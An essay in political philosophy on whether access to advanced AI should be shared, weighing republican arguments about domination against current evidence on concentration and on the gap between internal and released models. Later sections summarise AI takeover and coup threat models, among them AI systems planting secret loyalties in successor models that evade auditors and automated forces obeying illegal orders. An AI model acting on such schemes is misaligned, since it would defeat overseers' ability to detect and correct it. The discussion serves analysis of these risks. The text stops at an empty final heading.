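# Should Access to Advanced AI Be Widely Shared? The Arguments from Domination and Distributive Justice

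## What counts as access to advanced AI, and who has it now?

Advanced AI capability means what the strongest current AI systems can do for whoever directs them, together with the computing power (compute) needed to run them. Having access means being able to use such a system for one's own ends, without necessarily owning or controlling it. Most public debate about who should have access concerns misuse, such as whether a stranger might use a strong model to write malware or build a weapon. Two other arguments favour sharing access widely. The first is based on domination, which means being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, even if the agent never uses that power. According to this argument, if only a few people direct the strongest AI, they have this kind of power over everyone else. The second comes from distributive justice, the part of political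 philosophy concerned with who should get how much of what. According to this argument, unequal access is unjust even if it gives nobody power over anyone else.

Suppose a company trains a model much stronger than any it sells, and its staff use it to write code and plan research. The company keeps the model secure, breaks no law and harms no one, and the product its customers pay for works as well as before. Does anyone outside the company have a complaint? Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is already close to this position. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) for models that the company uses but does not offer to outsiders. The best of them is well ahead of anything it has released.

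At first glance, a company that keeps its best AI model to itself seems to wrong no one, just as a bakery doesn't wrong its customers by keeping its best loaves for the staff. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to say why, and which of three claims the difference supports. The first is that concentration is wrong, meaning that something is amiss when so few people have access to such a model. The second is that wide access is the remedy. This takes a further argument, since a person can agree that the company has too much power and still think that courts or regulators would deal with it better than sharing the model would. The third is that wide access is right all things considered. Someone who accepts the first two claims may still reject this one, because sharing the model might create dangers worse than the wrong it corrects. People can easily argue for the first claim and come away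 believing the third.

### Development, supply and control

The word "concentration" is confusing because it can refer to different things. An online essay, *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, separates how few organisations develop the leading models, how few supply them as services, and how few decide what the systems do. These numbers can differ. One developer could license its model to a hundred hosting companies, or two hosting companies could serve a billion people who each set their own tasks. According to the essay, development is becoming concentrated and supply is consolidating, while control remains fairly diffuse because so many users direct the systems they rent. Two people who both have their facts right can therefore disagree about whether AI is concentrated because one is counting laboratories and the other users.

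A reader of the essay objected that the dimensions form a chain, because whoever builds or hosts the models can cut off everyone else. The reader expected this to happen if AI began to advance very fast. The author replied by comparing access to AI with renting servers. Amazon ultimately controls the machines in its data centres, but the customers who rent them decide what software runs, since Amazon depends on their payments and could not use all those machines itself. Contracts and law could make this arrangement more secure, as they do for a bank account. The author conceded that people might turn out to have been wrong about who was in control, for instance if a government nationalised the companies.

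The reply is somewhat plausible for ordinary paid services, but it depends on the supplier needing its customers more than it needs the computing power they use. That is less certain for a developer whose best model helps to build the next one. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and their developers, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the recent speed-up in the company's progress, perhaps 80 percent, though it called the judgment substantially uncertain. Such a company has a valuable use for its own compute. If it keeps a model for internal use only, there are also no customers to lose and no contract to breach. The objector is right about a secretive company of this kind, because the same people develop, supply and control the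 model.

### From internal use to training one's own model

Access comes in steps. At the lowest, only the developer can use the model. At the next, the developer also admits partners it chooses, usually for a stated purpose. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Before the public could use the model, members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme used it to find and fix bugs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. The timing does not prove that the model caused the increase, but it suggests that vetted access is valuable to those who have it. Everyone else benefits from safer software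 but has no say in which partners are admitted.

A paid public service makes the model available to anyone who can pay and lives where the company sells access. Users choose their own tasks, but the developer sets the price, the limits and the forbidden uses. The developer can also withdraw the service or lose the ability to offer it, as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

Open weights go further, because the developer lets anyone download the model's trained parameters and cannot afterwards take them back. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that this moves the barrier to access instead of removing it. A proprietary service takes care of hardware and maintenance but ties users to one platform. Open weights free users from the platform but leave them to find the hardware and expertise themselves. A household without the hardware to run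 a very large model gains little by downloading it and will probably end up renting from a hosting company, though it can choose which one.

The highest level of access is the ability to train one's own model. For Anthropic's models, the obstacle is no longer one enormous computation, as people commonly picture it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and often far fewer. California's and New York's laws use that number as the threshold for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms, but adds that compute remains perhaps the most important resource, since experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training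 use huge amounts of it.

So a newcomer would need machines for years of trial and error, and also the methods learned from such trials, which the leading companies guard closely. When METR published its findings on Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A government that wanted to spread the means of training could buy chips for universities and still leave them far behind.

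These steps measure how secure someone's access to a model is, not how good the model is. A bank with vetted access to the world's strongest system may be much better placed than a university that owns an open-weight model from last year, even though the bank could lose its access tomorrow.

### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues write about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They distinguish the ways in which these agents can serve people unequally.

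Availability is a yes-or-no matter of whether a person can use at least one working agent. Sharp and colleagues distinguish this from access to a model, since turning a model into a dependable agent requires software and skill that fewer people have. Some people also choose not to use agents, for ethical or practical reasons. Quality covers the model's knowledge and reasoning, its speed, its reliability, the tools and databases it can use, and what Sharp and colleagues call its disposition. An aggressive manner, for example, helps an agent that negotiates deals but hurts one that answers complaints. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run at once. The paper's example is drug discovery, where a team of agents might run millions of simulations in parallel, which no single agent could do, however capable.

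Differences along these dimensions compound. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the task about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), while one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes it about 35 percent of the time (0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If one firm has a hundred of the better agents and a rival has one of the worse, then in the time the agents take for a single attempt, the firm can expect about 90 finished tasks and its rival about a third of one, a ratio of roughly 260 to 1. These numbers are invented but not extravagant, and the two firms would still count as equal if access were judged by availability alone.

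Sharp and colleagues point out that people with identical agents would still get different results, because they differ in their equipment and in how well they can direct an agent. They expect cheap, basic agents to spread widely while better reasoning and faster answers sell at a premium, an arrangement they call "pay-to-perform". But they also note that running a model keeps getting cheaper and that extra quality adds less and less benefit for many tasks, so a "good enough" agent may do nearly everything most people want.

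Surveys that compare how many people use AI in rich and poor countries, or in high and low income brackets, measure availability and little else. An office clerk who asks a free chatbot a question twice a month and a trader who runs a thousand agents overnight would both count as users. A country could therefore close the gap in such a survey while doing little about differences in the quality or quantity of AI that people can use.

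### How concentrated AI is in late 2026

Only a few organisations develop frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. These are only the leading developers that agreed to take part, and the Chinese developers, for example, are missing. No developer has kept the lead for good. The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by Epoch AI, combines scores on many tests into a single scale. From September 2024 to April 2025, the record among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, went from OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) to its o1 (142.7), then to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) and back to OpenAI with o3 (147.1). Anthropic has since joined them at the top.

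Counting developers, however, understates concentration if they depend on the same suppliers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) examines the whole supply chain, from chips through cloud services and models to the software and devices through which people use AI. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each occupy several of these layers, and NVIDIA holds a strategic position in specialised processors. Several models with different names may run in the same company's data centres on the same company's chips. Scale also reinforces itself, since compute makes better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute.

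On Marciniak's account, concentration is most dangerous when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions, and have nowhere to appeal. Marciniak does not conclude that concentration violates anyone's rights. The four conditions are sensible tests for a company that runs cloud services or office software, but they fit the secretive company badly because nobody outside it depends on its internal model. If there is something wrong with that company's position, dependence on a service cannot be the whole explanation.

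Open-weight models let the public use advanced AI without going through the leading companies, though the best of them trail the best proprietary models by some months. Epoch AI warns that the gap may be larger than it appears, because some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to the published tests.

### The gap between internal and public models

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how far a company's private models were ahead of its products. There is now an estimate for Anthropic, based on a chart in METR's report on the company. The chart shows the scores of public and internal models on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and places each internal model at the date when most employees could use it. METR did not calculate the average gap. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, 2026), an online post arguing that companies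 should do their research only with models they have released, calculates it day by day from the chart. The gap averaged about 5 points from late February to late September 2026, or 5.4 allowing for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable model.

Kaplan's December figures, as 机器之心 reports them, carry the comparison forward.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Status | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
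| June | Claude Fable 5 | Released | 169.9 |
| August | Claude Fable 5.1 | Released | 174.6 |
| August | Unnamed | Internal only | 175.8 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Released | 177.4 |
| September | Unnamed | Internal only | 181.8 |
| November | Unnamed | Internal only | 186.3 |

Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, scores 179.4, which is 6.9 points below the November internal model. How much time that gap represents depends on the assumed rate of progress. Epoch AI puts the long-run rise of the frontier at 14 points a year, so a gap of five points would represent a little over four months and a gap of 6.9 points about six. But Anthropic's released models improved faster than that, gaining 7.5 points from Fable 5 in June to Opus 5.5 in September. At that pace, the same gaps would represent about two months and not quite three. Staff access is also ahead of public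 access without any assumed rate, since the model Anthropic's staff had in September scores higher than anything the company had released by early December.

The gap also changes over time, shrinking when a model is released and growing until the next release. In a risk report covering the position on 15 July, Anthropic described its most capable internal-only model as slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5, but weaker in some areas. The internal model it had in August scores just 1.2 points higher than Fable 5.1, which it released that month.

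The points summarise performance on well-specified tasks, and METR regards the link between that performance and usefulness in the wider world as uncertain. Many of the tests are also close to saturation, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher. A five-point gap might therefore reflect a large practical difference or a trivial one.

OpenAI has an unreleased model too. In November it published a history of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. 机器之心 reports losses of 0.761 for the released GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for its unreleased successor. Nobody can confidently convert this difference into points on Anthropic's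 index. OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but are more than fifteen points apart on the index, because o1's advantage came from later training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

The public knows these figures because two companies decided to release them within two weeks of each other. Google has made no comparable disclosure, and even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, had to leave out most of its best evidence. Outsiders who have grounds for complaint against a company with a much stronger private model will usually be unable to know it.

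## Why would it be wrong for a few to hold such power if they harmed no one?

Republican political philosophers, named for the Roman republic and not the American party, hold that people can have a complaint against a power even if its holder never uses it. Roman writers contrasted the free person, or *liber*, with the slave, who lived under the will of a master, or *dominus*. Philip Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that they considered the slave unfree because of this dependence, however much latitude the master allowed. Pettit has done more than any other living philosopher to turn this idea into a modern theory, and writers who apply it to AI usually start from his definitions.

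### The kind master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a group of slaves whose master means well. The law lets him whip them whenever he likes, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. By the same definition, a slave becomes freer as he gets better at reading his master's moods and keeping out of trouble. *Republicanism* observes that many people find such conclusions hard to accept. The well-meaning master's slaves certainly have better lives than the cruel master's, but they don't seem to have more freedom.

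In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain this reaction by noting that the slave can do as he pleases only while his master remains well disposed toward him. He therefore acts by permission even when nobody stops him. Republicans apply the same argument to whole peoples. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 of the lightly governed American colonists that a power able to make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

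Like the kind master, a company that keeps its best model for its own staff harms no one. Whether it also dominates others, as he does, depends on what domination is.

### From interference to the domination of a person

Pettit begins his definition with interference. Someone interferes with your choice by removing an option, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it to you, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates this with a bicycle. Someone who runs over your bicycle removes the option of riding it, someone who slashes the tyre replaces that option with riding it after a repair, and someone who tells you that only idiots cycle misrepresents the option, if you are credulous enough to believe it.

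An agent dominates you in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets the worker speak freely at election time. For Pettit, the worker has latitude of speech but not liberty, because the employer still ultimately decides whether the worker may speak.

Republican theorists traditionally call such power arbitrary, meaning that nothing effectively checks it. The term can mislead, because the holder may use this power after long thought and for excellent reasons. Pettit therefore distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference, and only in the second is "arbitrary" a criticism of the decisions themselves.

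Someone can block one of your choices without wronging you, for instance by taking the last seat in a café. For Pettit, domination is clearly objectionable when it extends to the basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a given society and that everyone can enjoy at once. His examples include managing your own affairs, communicating and associating with others, moving house, acquiring material resources and making contracts. A free person is adequately protected in these choices, and as well protected as anyone else. The basic liberties change with technology and culture, so using a capable AI system might one day be among them. The argument from domination doesn't depend on that, because it concerns what the holder of a strong AI could do to liberties that people already have.

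Pettit uses the "eyeball test" to judge how much protection is adequate. People have enough when they can look others in the eye and the others' power to interfere gives them no good reason for fear or deference. Feelings don't settle whether the test is met, since a timid person may cringe before someone who has no power over them, and a brave slave may stare down a master. Protection doesn't have to be complete. If a rich neighbour could do you only trivial harm, or if the prospect of ostracism would clearly be enough to stop them, you have no good reason to defer.

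People can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who learns years later that another person had such power over them learns that they were less free than they thought. But the dominating party must know about its power, because Pettit thinks that someone unaware of having the means to interfere isn't strictly able to interfere. So outsiders' complaint against a company is no weaker if they don't know what its private model can do, but it is weaker if the company itself doesn't know. A developer that had trained a model able to break into any bank, but had never tested it for this, would not yet dominate the banks' customers. This result is awkward because it gives developers a reason not to test their models for dangerous abilities.

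### Lovett's three conditions

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett argues that one party dominates another when the weaker party depends on their relationship, the stronger party has more power within it, and that power is arbitrary. Maas (2025) applies this theory to AI in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, and stresses that each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Maas focuses mostly on systems that make decisions about people, such as one that a bank uses to assess loan applications. Applicants depend on the bank and the system's developers for something they want, and have little means of holding either to account.

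The fact that nobody outside a company relies on its private model does not by itself defeat a complaint of domination, because Lovett measures dependence by how hard it would be to leave the relationship. An employee who can easily find an equally good job depends little on the boss. A slave depends heavily on his master because it is so hard to leave, not because he values the master's services. If a private model let its owner interfere with people who had never been customers, they could not escape by cancelling a subscription. Lovett does require a relationship in which each party's actions depend partly on the other's, so secret power over complete strangers would be a borderline case for him. Pettit's account covers that case more easily, since he thinks even an opportunistic mugger dominates the victim.

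Lovett stopped requiring unequal power for domination in 2022, after Andreas Schmidt gave the example of two perfectly matched gunslingers. Whoever draws first can kill the other, so each is at the other's mercy. If Lovett was right, a company's power isn't objectionable simply because its AI is better than everyone else's. The lead matters because it may leave nobody able to check the company.

Lovett and Pettit also differ over what makes power arbitrary. For Lovett, power is less arbitrary the more reliably it is subject to effective rules that everyone concerned knows. Pettit thinks that the people under the power must share in controlling it. In one of Lovett's examples, a ruling group agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them, expecting to give up little because the rules are made for its own benefit. By Lovett's standard, its subjects now suffer less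 domination, though they may still be oppressed. Similarly, a developer that drafted rules to suit itself and then let outsiders enforce them strictly would come closer to meeting Lovett's standard than Pettit's.

### The argument applied to AI

The republican argument against concentrated AI can now be written out in full:

1. An agent dominates people if it can interfere, at will or nearly so, in their basic liberties. (Definition)
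2. It is wrong to permit domination that a society could avoid at an acceptable cost. (Moral)
3. Whoever directs AI much stronger than other people's can use it to interfere in their basic liberties. (Factual)
4. Nothing outside the holder effectively checks this power. (Mostly factual, though deciding how much of a check is enough takes moral judgment)
5. A few developers direct such AI, or soon will. (Factual)
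6. Society could remove or check their power at an acceptable cost. (Partly factual, partly moral)
7. Therefore, it is or soon will be wrong to leave those developers with this power, even if they never harm anyone. (Conclusion)

The second premise follows Lovett, who argued that it is wrong to perpetrate or permit "unnecessary domination". He needs the qualification because some domination may be unavoidable. Young children are subject to their parents' power, for instance, but few people want to abolish families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism replies that children's rights improved family life by making parental power less arbitrary, and that we may have to accept what remains in order to have families at all. A defender of the leading AI companies could similarly say that we have to accept some unchecked power in order to develop AI safely. This would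 challenge only the sixth premise.

The third premise requires showing how better AI gives some people power over others, which philosophy can't do. A lead of a few points on a capability index might not give anyone such power.

The conclusion supports the claim that it is wrong for a few people to control the strongest AI, but it doesn't establish that wide access is the remedy.

The conclusion also does not imply that the developers have done wrong. Pettit warns against treating every complaint about domination as an accusation. There may be no offender, and the complaint may properly go to the state, which can change the arrangement. A developer could accept every premise and ask for a law to restrain its own power.

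### Why good intentions are no answer

None of the premises refers to what the developers want. Their good intentions could defeat the argument only if they counted as a check under the fourth premise, and republicans deny that they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, Lovett held in 2010 that self-regulation by the powerful cannot even reduce domination, and Pettit requires external checks. A check has to constrain the powerful even if they change their minds, which their own good intentions can't do.

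Suppose a developer publishes a policy against using its models to harm outsiders, but can change the policy at will. The policy then describes only what the developer currently intends. It would limit the developer's power if a court could enforce it. Republican theorists want to limit power in this way, which is different from improving the character of whoever holds it.

Some philosophers think this view misses what the victims of domination mostly object to. Suppose that Columbus had sailed around the edges of the Americas without landing, and that Europeans never used their power to destroy the societies there. Pettit's definition suggests that we should still call this European domination, provided the Europeans knew what they could do, but that sounds strained. Republicans can answer that domination and harm are separate wrongs, and that the harm was much worse. This answer is reasonable,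 but it implies that a complaint against a company that never harms anyone may be fairly modest.

### Does only the probability of interference matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, think they can explain why a kind master's slaves are unfree without republican theory. Their account of freedom counts likely interference as well as actual interference. Carter, in a passage quoted in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, says that people under domination are less free because "the probability of their suffering constraints is always greater", other things being equal, than it would otherwise be. Kind masters die, run into debt and lose their tempers, so their slaves face a serious risk of interference. But if the risk falls almost to nothing, so does the unfreedom. Kramer's example is a gentle giant who could overpower anyone around him but never does.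 On this view, people who can be nearly certain that a developer will never turn its AI on them have almost no grounds for complaint.

Republicans care about how likely a developer would be to succeed if it tried to interfere with you. The overall probability of interference is that probability multiplied by the probability that the developer comes to want to interfere. Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance of turning hostile and would then succeed 90 percent of the time, while another has a 90 percent chance of turning hostile but would succeed only 1 percent of the time. The probability of interference is 0.9 percent in both cases, so on Carter and Kramer's view you are equally free with respect to both developers. Lovett and Pettit define protection by the probability of success alone. They hold that your chance of escaping interference should be as high as possible however the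 other party is inclined, even if hostility is unlikely. By that standard you are well protected against the second developer and hardly protected against the first.

Republicans often use cases of flattery to explain why *s* should matter so much. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, repeats Pettit's example of someone who praises a belligerent spouse to avoid the spouse's temper. The praise makes interference less likely, so the flatterer seems to have become freer. By the same reasoning, a newspaper would become freer by dropping its critical coverage to stay on good terms with a powerful developer.

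Carter and Kramer could reasonably reply that the newspaper can no longer criticise the developer and also be left in peace, so if we count everything it could do without being stopped, it has become less free. The two sides then really disagree only about a power-holder so reliably benign that it wouldn't interfere even with people who insulted it. Pettit thinks such power is a concern in itself, however unlikely it is to be used, while Carter and Kramer see nothing left to worry about. It's hard to find an argument that settles this without assuming one view or the other.

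Ian Shapiro's example of a playground bully suggests that the probability of harm matters more than republicans sometimes imply. The bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he attacks only the black children. Pettit's definition seems to imply that he dominates the white children too. Even if he does, the black children are plainly much worse off, because they are the ones he is likely to attack.

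This dispute makes only a limited difference for AI. A developer that relied on the probability view would need to show that *h* is tiny and will stay tiny through changes of management, ownership and government. Outsiders can inspect laws and security arrangements more easily than future intentions. Someone who agrees with Carter and Kramer could therefore still want checks on a company whose future conduct nobody can vouch for, though they would accept weaker checks as their confidence in that conduct grew.

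The gentle giant also worries republicans less if he lives in an ordinary town, where he can't interfere with people at will because the police and his neighbours would punish him for an assault. He is a problem only if he is stronger than all of them together. A company would pose the same problem if its AI could defeat the efforts of the police, the courts and its rivals. If they could still restrain the company, the fourth premise would be false.

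### Could any group combine against you?

If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, everyone is always unfree. Carter and Ronen Shnayderman (2019), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, press this objection against a view inspired by republicanism. Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny have made a similar case against Pettit's own theory.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, starts from the republican demand that citizens control the state, since otherwise the state would be their master. If a government turned against democracy, citizens would have to resist it together, even though they have no standing organisation for doing so. So republicans must say that people who could team up already have power as a group. But then the customers in your local café have power over you, because they could team up to throw you out. Only self-restraint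 prevents them, and republicans don't count self-restraint as a check. Everyone would therefore be subject to domination by countless possible groups, whatever the laws were.

Kolodny, whose own theory concerns relations of inferiority between people, thinks it plausible that you would suffer encroachment if everyone else's will turned against you. If Simpson and Kolodny are right, the argument about AI loses its point. A company with a powerful model might dominate everyone else, but so would the customers in the café, and society could take the model away without making anyone free.

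Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living near her route could attack her successfully if they acted together. But even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't act as a team unless each knew that the other wanted to, knew that the other knew it, and could see a workable plan, such as where and when to meet. Strangers normally don't know these things, and asking around would be risky. So the two neighbours don't dominate the jogger, although they might come to.

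Sometimes a group already meets these conditions. Lovett and Pettit describe a black customer entering a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of the white customers tells the newcomer to leave, the others will back up the order. The white customers can act together as soon as they choose, so they dominate the newcomer even if none of them acts.

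Pettit explains the distinction using two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, given its nature, resources and knowledge. Or it may be possible *that* such an agent will arise, or that an existing one will gain the means to interfere. Only the first is domination; the second is a risk that deserves concern in proportion to its probability.

A company that has already trained a model of the kind described in the third premise can interfere now, because it has managers who can decide to use the model, staff to carry out the decision, and knowledge of what the model can do. A company that has only the chips, money and researchers to train such a model might acquire the same power later. People may have good reason to watch it closely, but it doesn't yet dominate them. A republican can therefore object to the company that has the model without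 objecting in the same way to every company that owns a data centre.

This distinction is less clear in borderline cases. Lovett and Pettit say that a team can have the power to interfere before it has a plan, if its members know how to get together and make one. By the same reasoning, a company with a tested training recipe and enough idle chips to finish a model in six weeks might already have the power, though it could use it only after a delay, while a company that would first need to make new discoveries does not. Whether a company has the power seems to depend on how far its own decision would be enough to bring that power about.

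The leading developers taken together are also a difficult case. Simpson imagines three masters, any two of whom can control a slave together, but none alone. Lovett and Pettit deny that these masters necessarily dominate the slave, since they may not know one another's wishes or have a plan. But they concede that so few people could easily learn one another's wishes and make a plan, and that the slave may have good reason to fear them even before they do. A handful of AI companies could also combine far more easily than strangers could. If no single company could dominate the public but two or three could do so together, republicans would have reason to want laws that made combining harder, even before any domination began.

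Kolodny objects that a group's ignorance of its own strength is hardly an external constraint, and that the group is likely to discover that strength. Pettit accepts the second point but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists. This distinction answers the charge that domination is everywhere, but it matters little in practice where a group could form quickly and easily.

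### Would a friendly superintelligence be a master?

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that an AI could itself dominate humanity, rather than just being the instrument of a company or group that does. Sparrow is concerned with superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Many people who fear such a system hope to make it friendly, so that it would look after human interests, but Sparrow thinks this would leave us in the position of pets. A kind owner may let a dog run and play around the house, but can take that freedom away at any time.

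Sparrow argues that even if a friendly superintelligence interfered only for our own good, it would still be a dictator, because power used in our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it. Perhaps the system could ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, as a civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, but points out that citizens can ultimately overthrow their government. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to restrain it.

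Sparrow argues that even a guarantee that the system would never want to harm us would not be enough, because it could still harm us if it wanted to. We would know that we survived only because it let us, and we would have a strong incentive to pander to it.

This last step is open to question, because Pettit himself allows that an internal obstacle can reduce domination if it actually disables the powerful party, as a deep-seated neurosis might. A superintelligence incapable of wanting to interfere might meet this condition. Sparrow considers hard limits of this kind, but doubts that anyone could impose them and wonders whether a system subject to them would still be an agent. He adds that if its motives were fixed, its idea of our interests might diverge from our own.

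Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no wills or intentions. If this were true even of a superintelligence, any domination would come from the people directing it, and the numbered argument would apply to them. Sparrow's argument applies only to a system that acts on its own purposes and that nobody can overrule.

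Sharing access to a superintelligence would not meet Sparrow's complaint, because nobody directs the system that Sparrow describes. Sharing an AI that people do direct might reduce domination by giving others some of the power that a few people had. But users of Sparrow's superintelligence would be like subjects whose king grants each of them a daily audience. They might get more of what they asked for, but the king could stop listening whenever he liked. Giving each person a separate superintelligence would not help either if its user could not control it. Sparrow concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do that research at all.

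## How does having better AI become power over other people?

The republican argument against concentrated AI assumes that people who direct much stronger AI than everyone else can use it to interfere in others' basic liberties. This is easy to take for granted because "power" has two meanings. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. For example, a company whose AI designs better drugs has more power to cure people, but that alone doesn't give it power over anyone.

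Bales discusses AI systems that seize power for themselves. He observes that writers on this subject have mostly argued that such systems could become very powerful, and have paid less attention to whether humans would lose power as a result. Arguments about companies and governments can easily have the same gap if they establish that AI could make these organizations powerful, but not that other people would lose power.

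Power over people isn't always objectionable either. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their good. He reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over someone, and mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate. On Pettit's view, legitimacy would depend on whether the players control the coach's power, for instance because they could have the coach replaced. So anyone who thinks that better AI leads to domination has to show that it gives its holders power over other people and that nothing effectively checks this power.

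### Rulers who no longer need cooperation

Rulers and owners depend on people who could refuse to help them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Workforces of this size limit what the people at the top can do, since some workers may resign, leak information or deliberately work slowly. If AI did the work, this limit would disappear, and a ruler would have more power over other people even without a new weapon to use against them.

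For this to happen, AI has to do the work well enough without people, institutions have to install it, and it has to obey the person at the top even against the law. The last condition is far from guaranteed. Hamilton reports that Sparks and Jayaram argue algorithms could reduce domination because they remove officials' discretion in applying the law. A tax office whose AI follows the statute might be harder to corrupt than one staffed by clerks. Automation could therefore strengthen or remove the check on the person at the top, depending on whose instructions the AI puts first.

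*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, develops the pessimistic case. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber offence. The first danger is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey his orders. If developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority, the robots may carry out some illegal orders.

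The second danger is hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then do the same to its successors, including one that a government or an army eventually buys. Auditors with much weaker AI might not notice. The third danger is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep the strongest capabilities for themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, because it helps a leader plant loyalties and hide them.

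A small force may be enough to carry out a coup. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed by making soldiers expect them to succeed. Soldiers who dislike the new regime still obey it if they think everyone else does. Lovett and Pettit offer a similar point as reassurance, that strangers can't combine to attack a jogger if they don't know one another's wishes, but the same ignorance prevents soldiers from combining to resist a coup. Davidson thinks a plot could work if a tenth of an automated army were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

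### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

The report's summary calls the risk significant but puts no number on it. In the interview, Davidson put the risk for the United States at 10 percent, but called the figure "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI, that little will restrain their chief executives, and that those executives will want somewhat more influence. He is less sure that anyone would plant a secret loyalty before the world had put checks in place, or that the plan would then work. As a rough guide, he supposed that two such steps each had a 40 percent chance.

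Two steps at 40 percent each give 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). For the total to be 10 percent, the background conditions would have to hold about 60 percent of the time. Davidson also wondered whether the figure should be higher, since a company and a president could each stage a coup by a different route. The number is one well-informed person's guess rather than a measurement.

Davidson's headline figure is also the wrong number for the argument from domination, because it factors in the chance that an executive would attempt something so egregious. Republicans care only about how likely an attempt would be to succeed. If that chance is about 40 percent once superintelligent AI exists, they have much more to worry about than the headline figure suggests.

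Davidson gives reasons to think a company would find it hard to stage a coup. A secret loyalty in a model would have to escape detection by tests that nobody has invented yet, because if someone keeps a copy of the model, an auditor could expose the plot five years later. An army would also run hundreds of specialised systems, and its contractors would review the designs. A president has an easier task, because he can demand loyal systems openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step.

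Forethought argued in April 2025 that all three dangers required AI far beyond what then existed. Models have improved a great deal since, so this reassurance is out of date, more so for AI developers than for armies. Inside a leading developer, AI already does some of the work of the employees whose refusal would matter most, and METR guessed that it accounted for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Armies still need soldiers, and Davidson describes American military personnel as very much opposed to breaking the law. He says that Donald Trump met with friction when he sought their help in deterring protests.

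### Economic dependence

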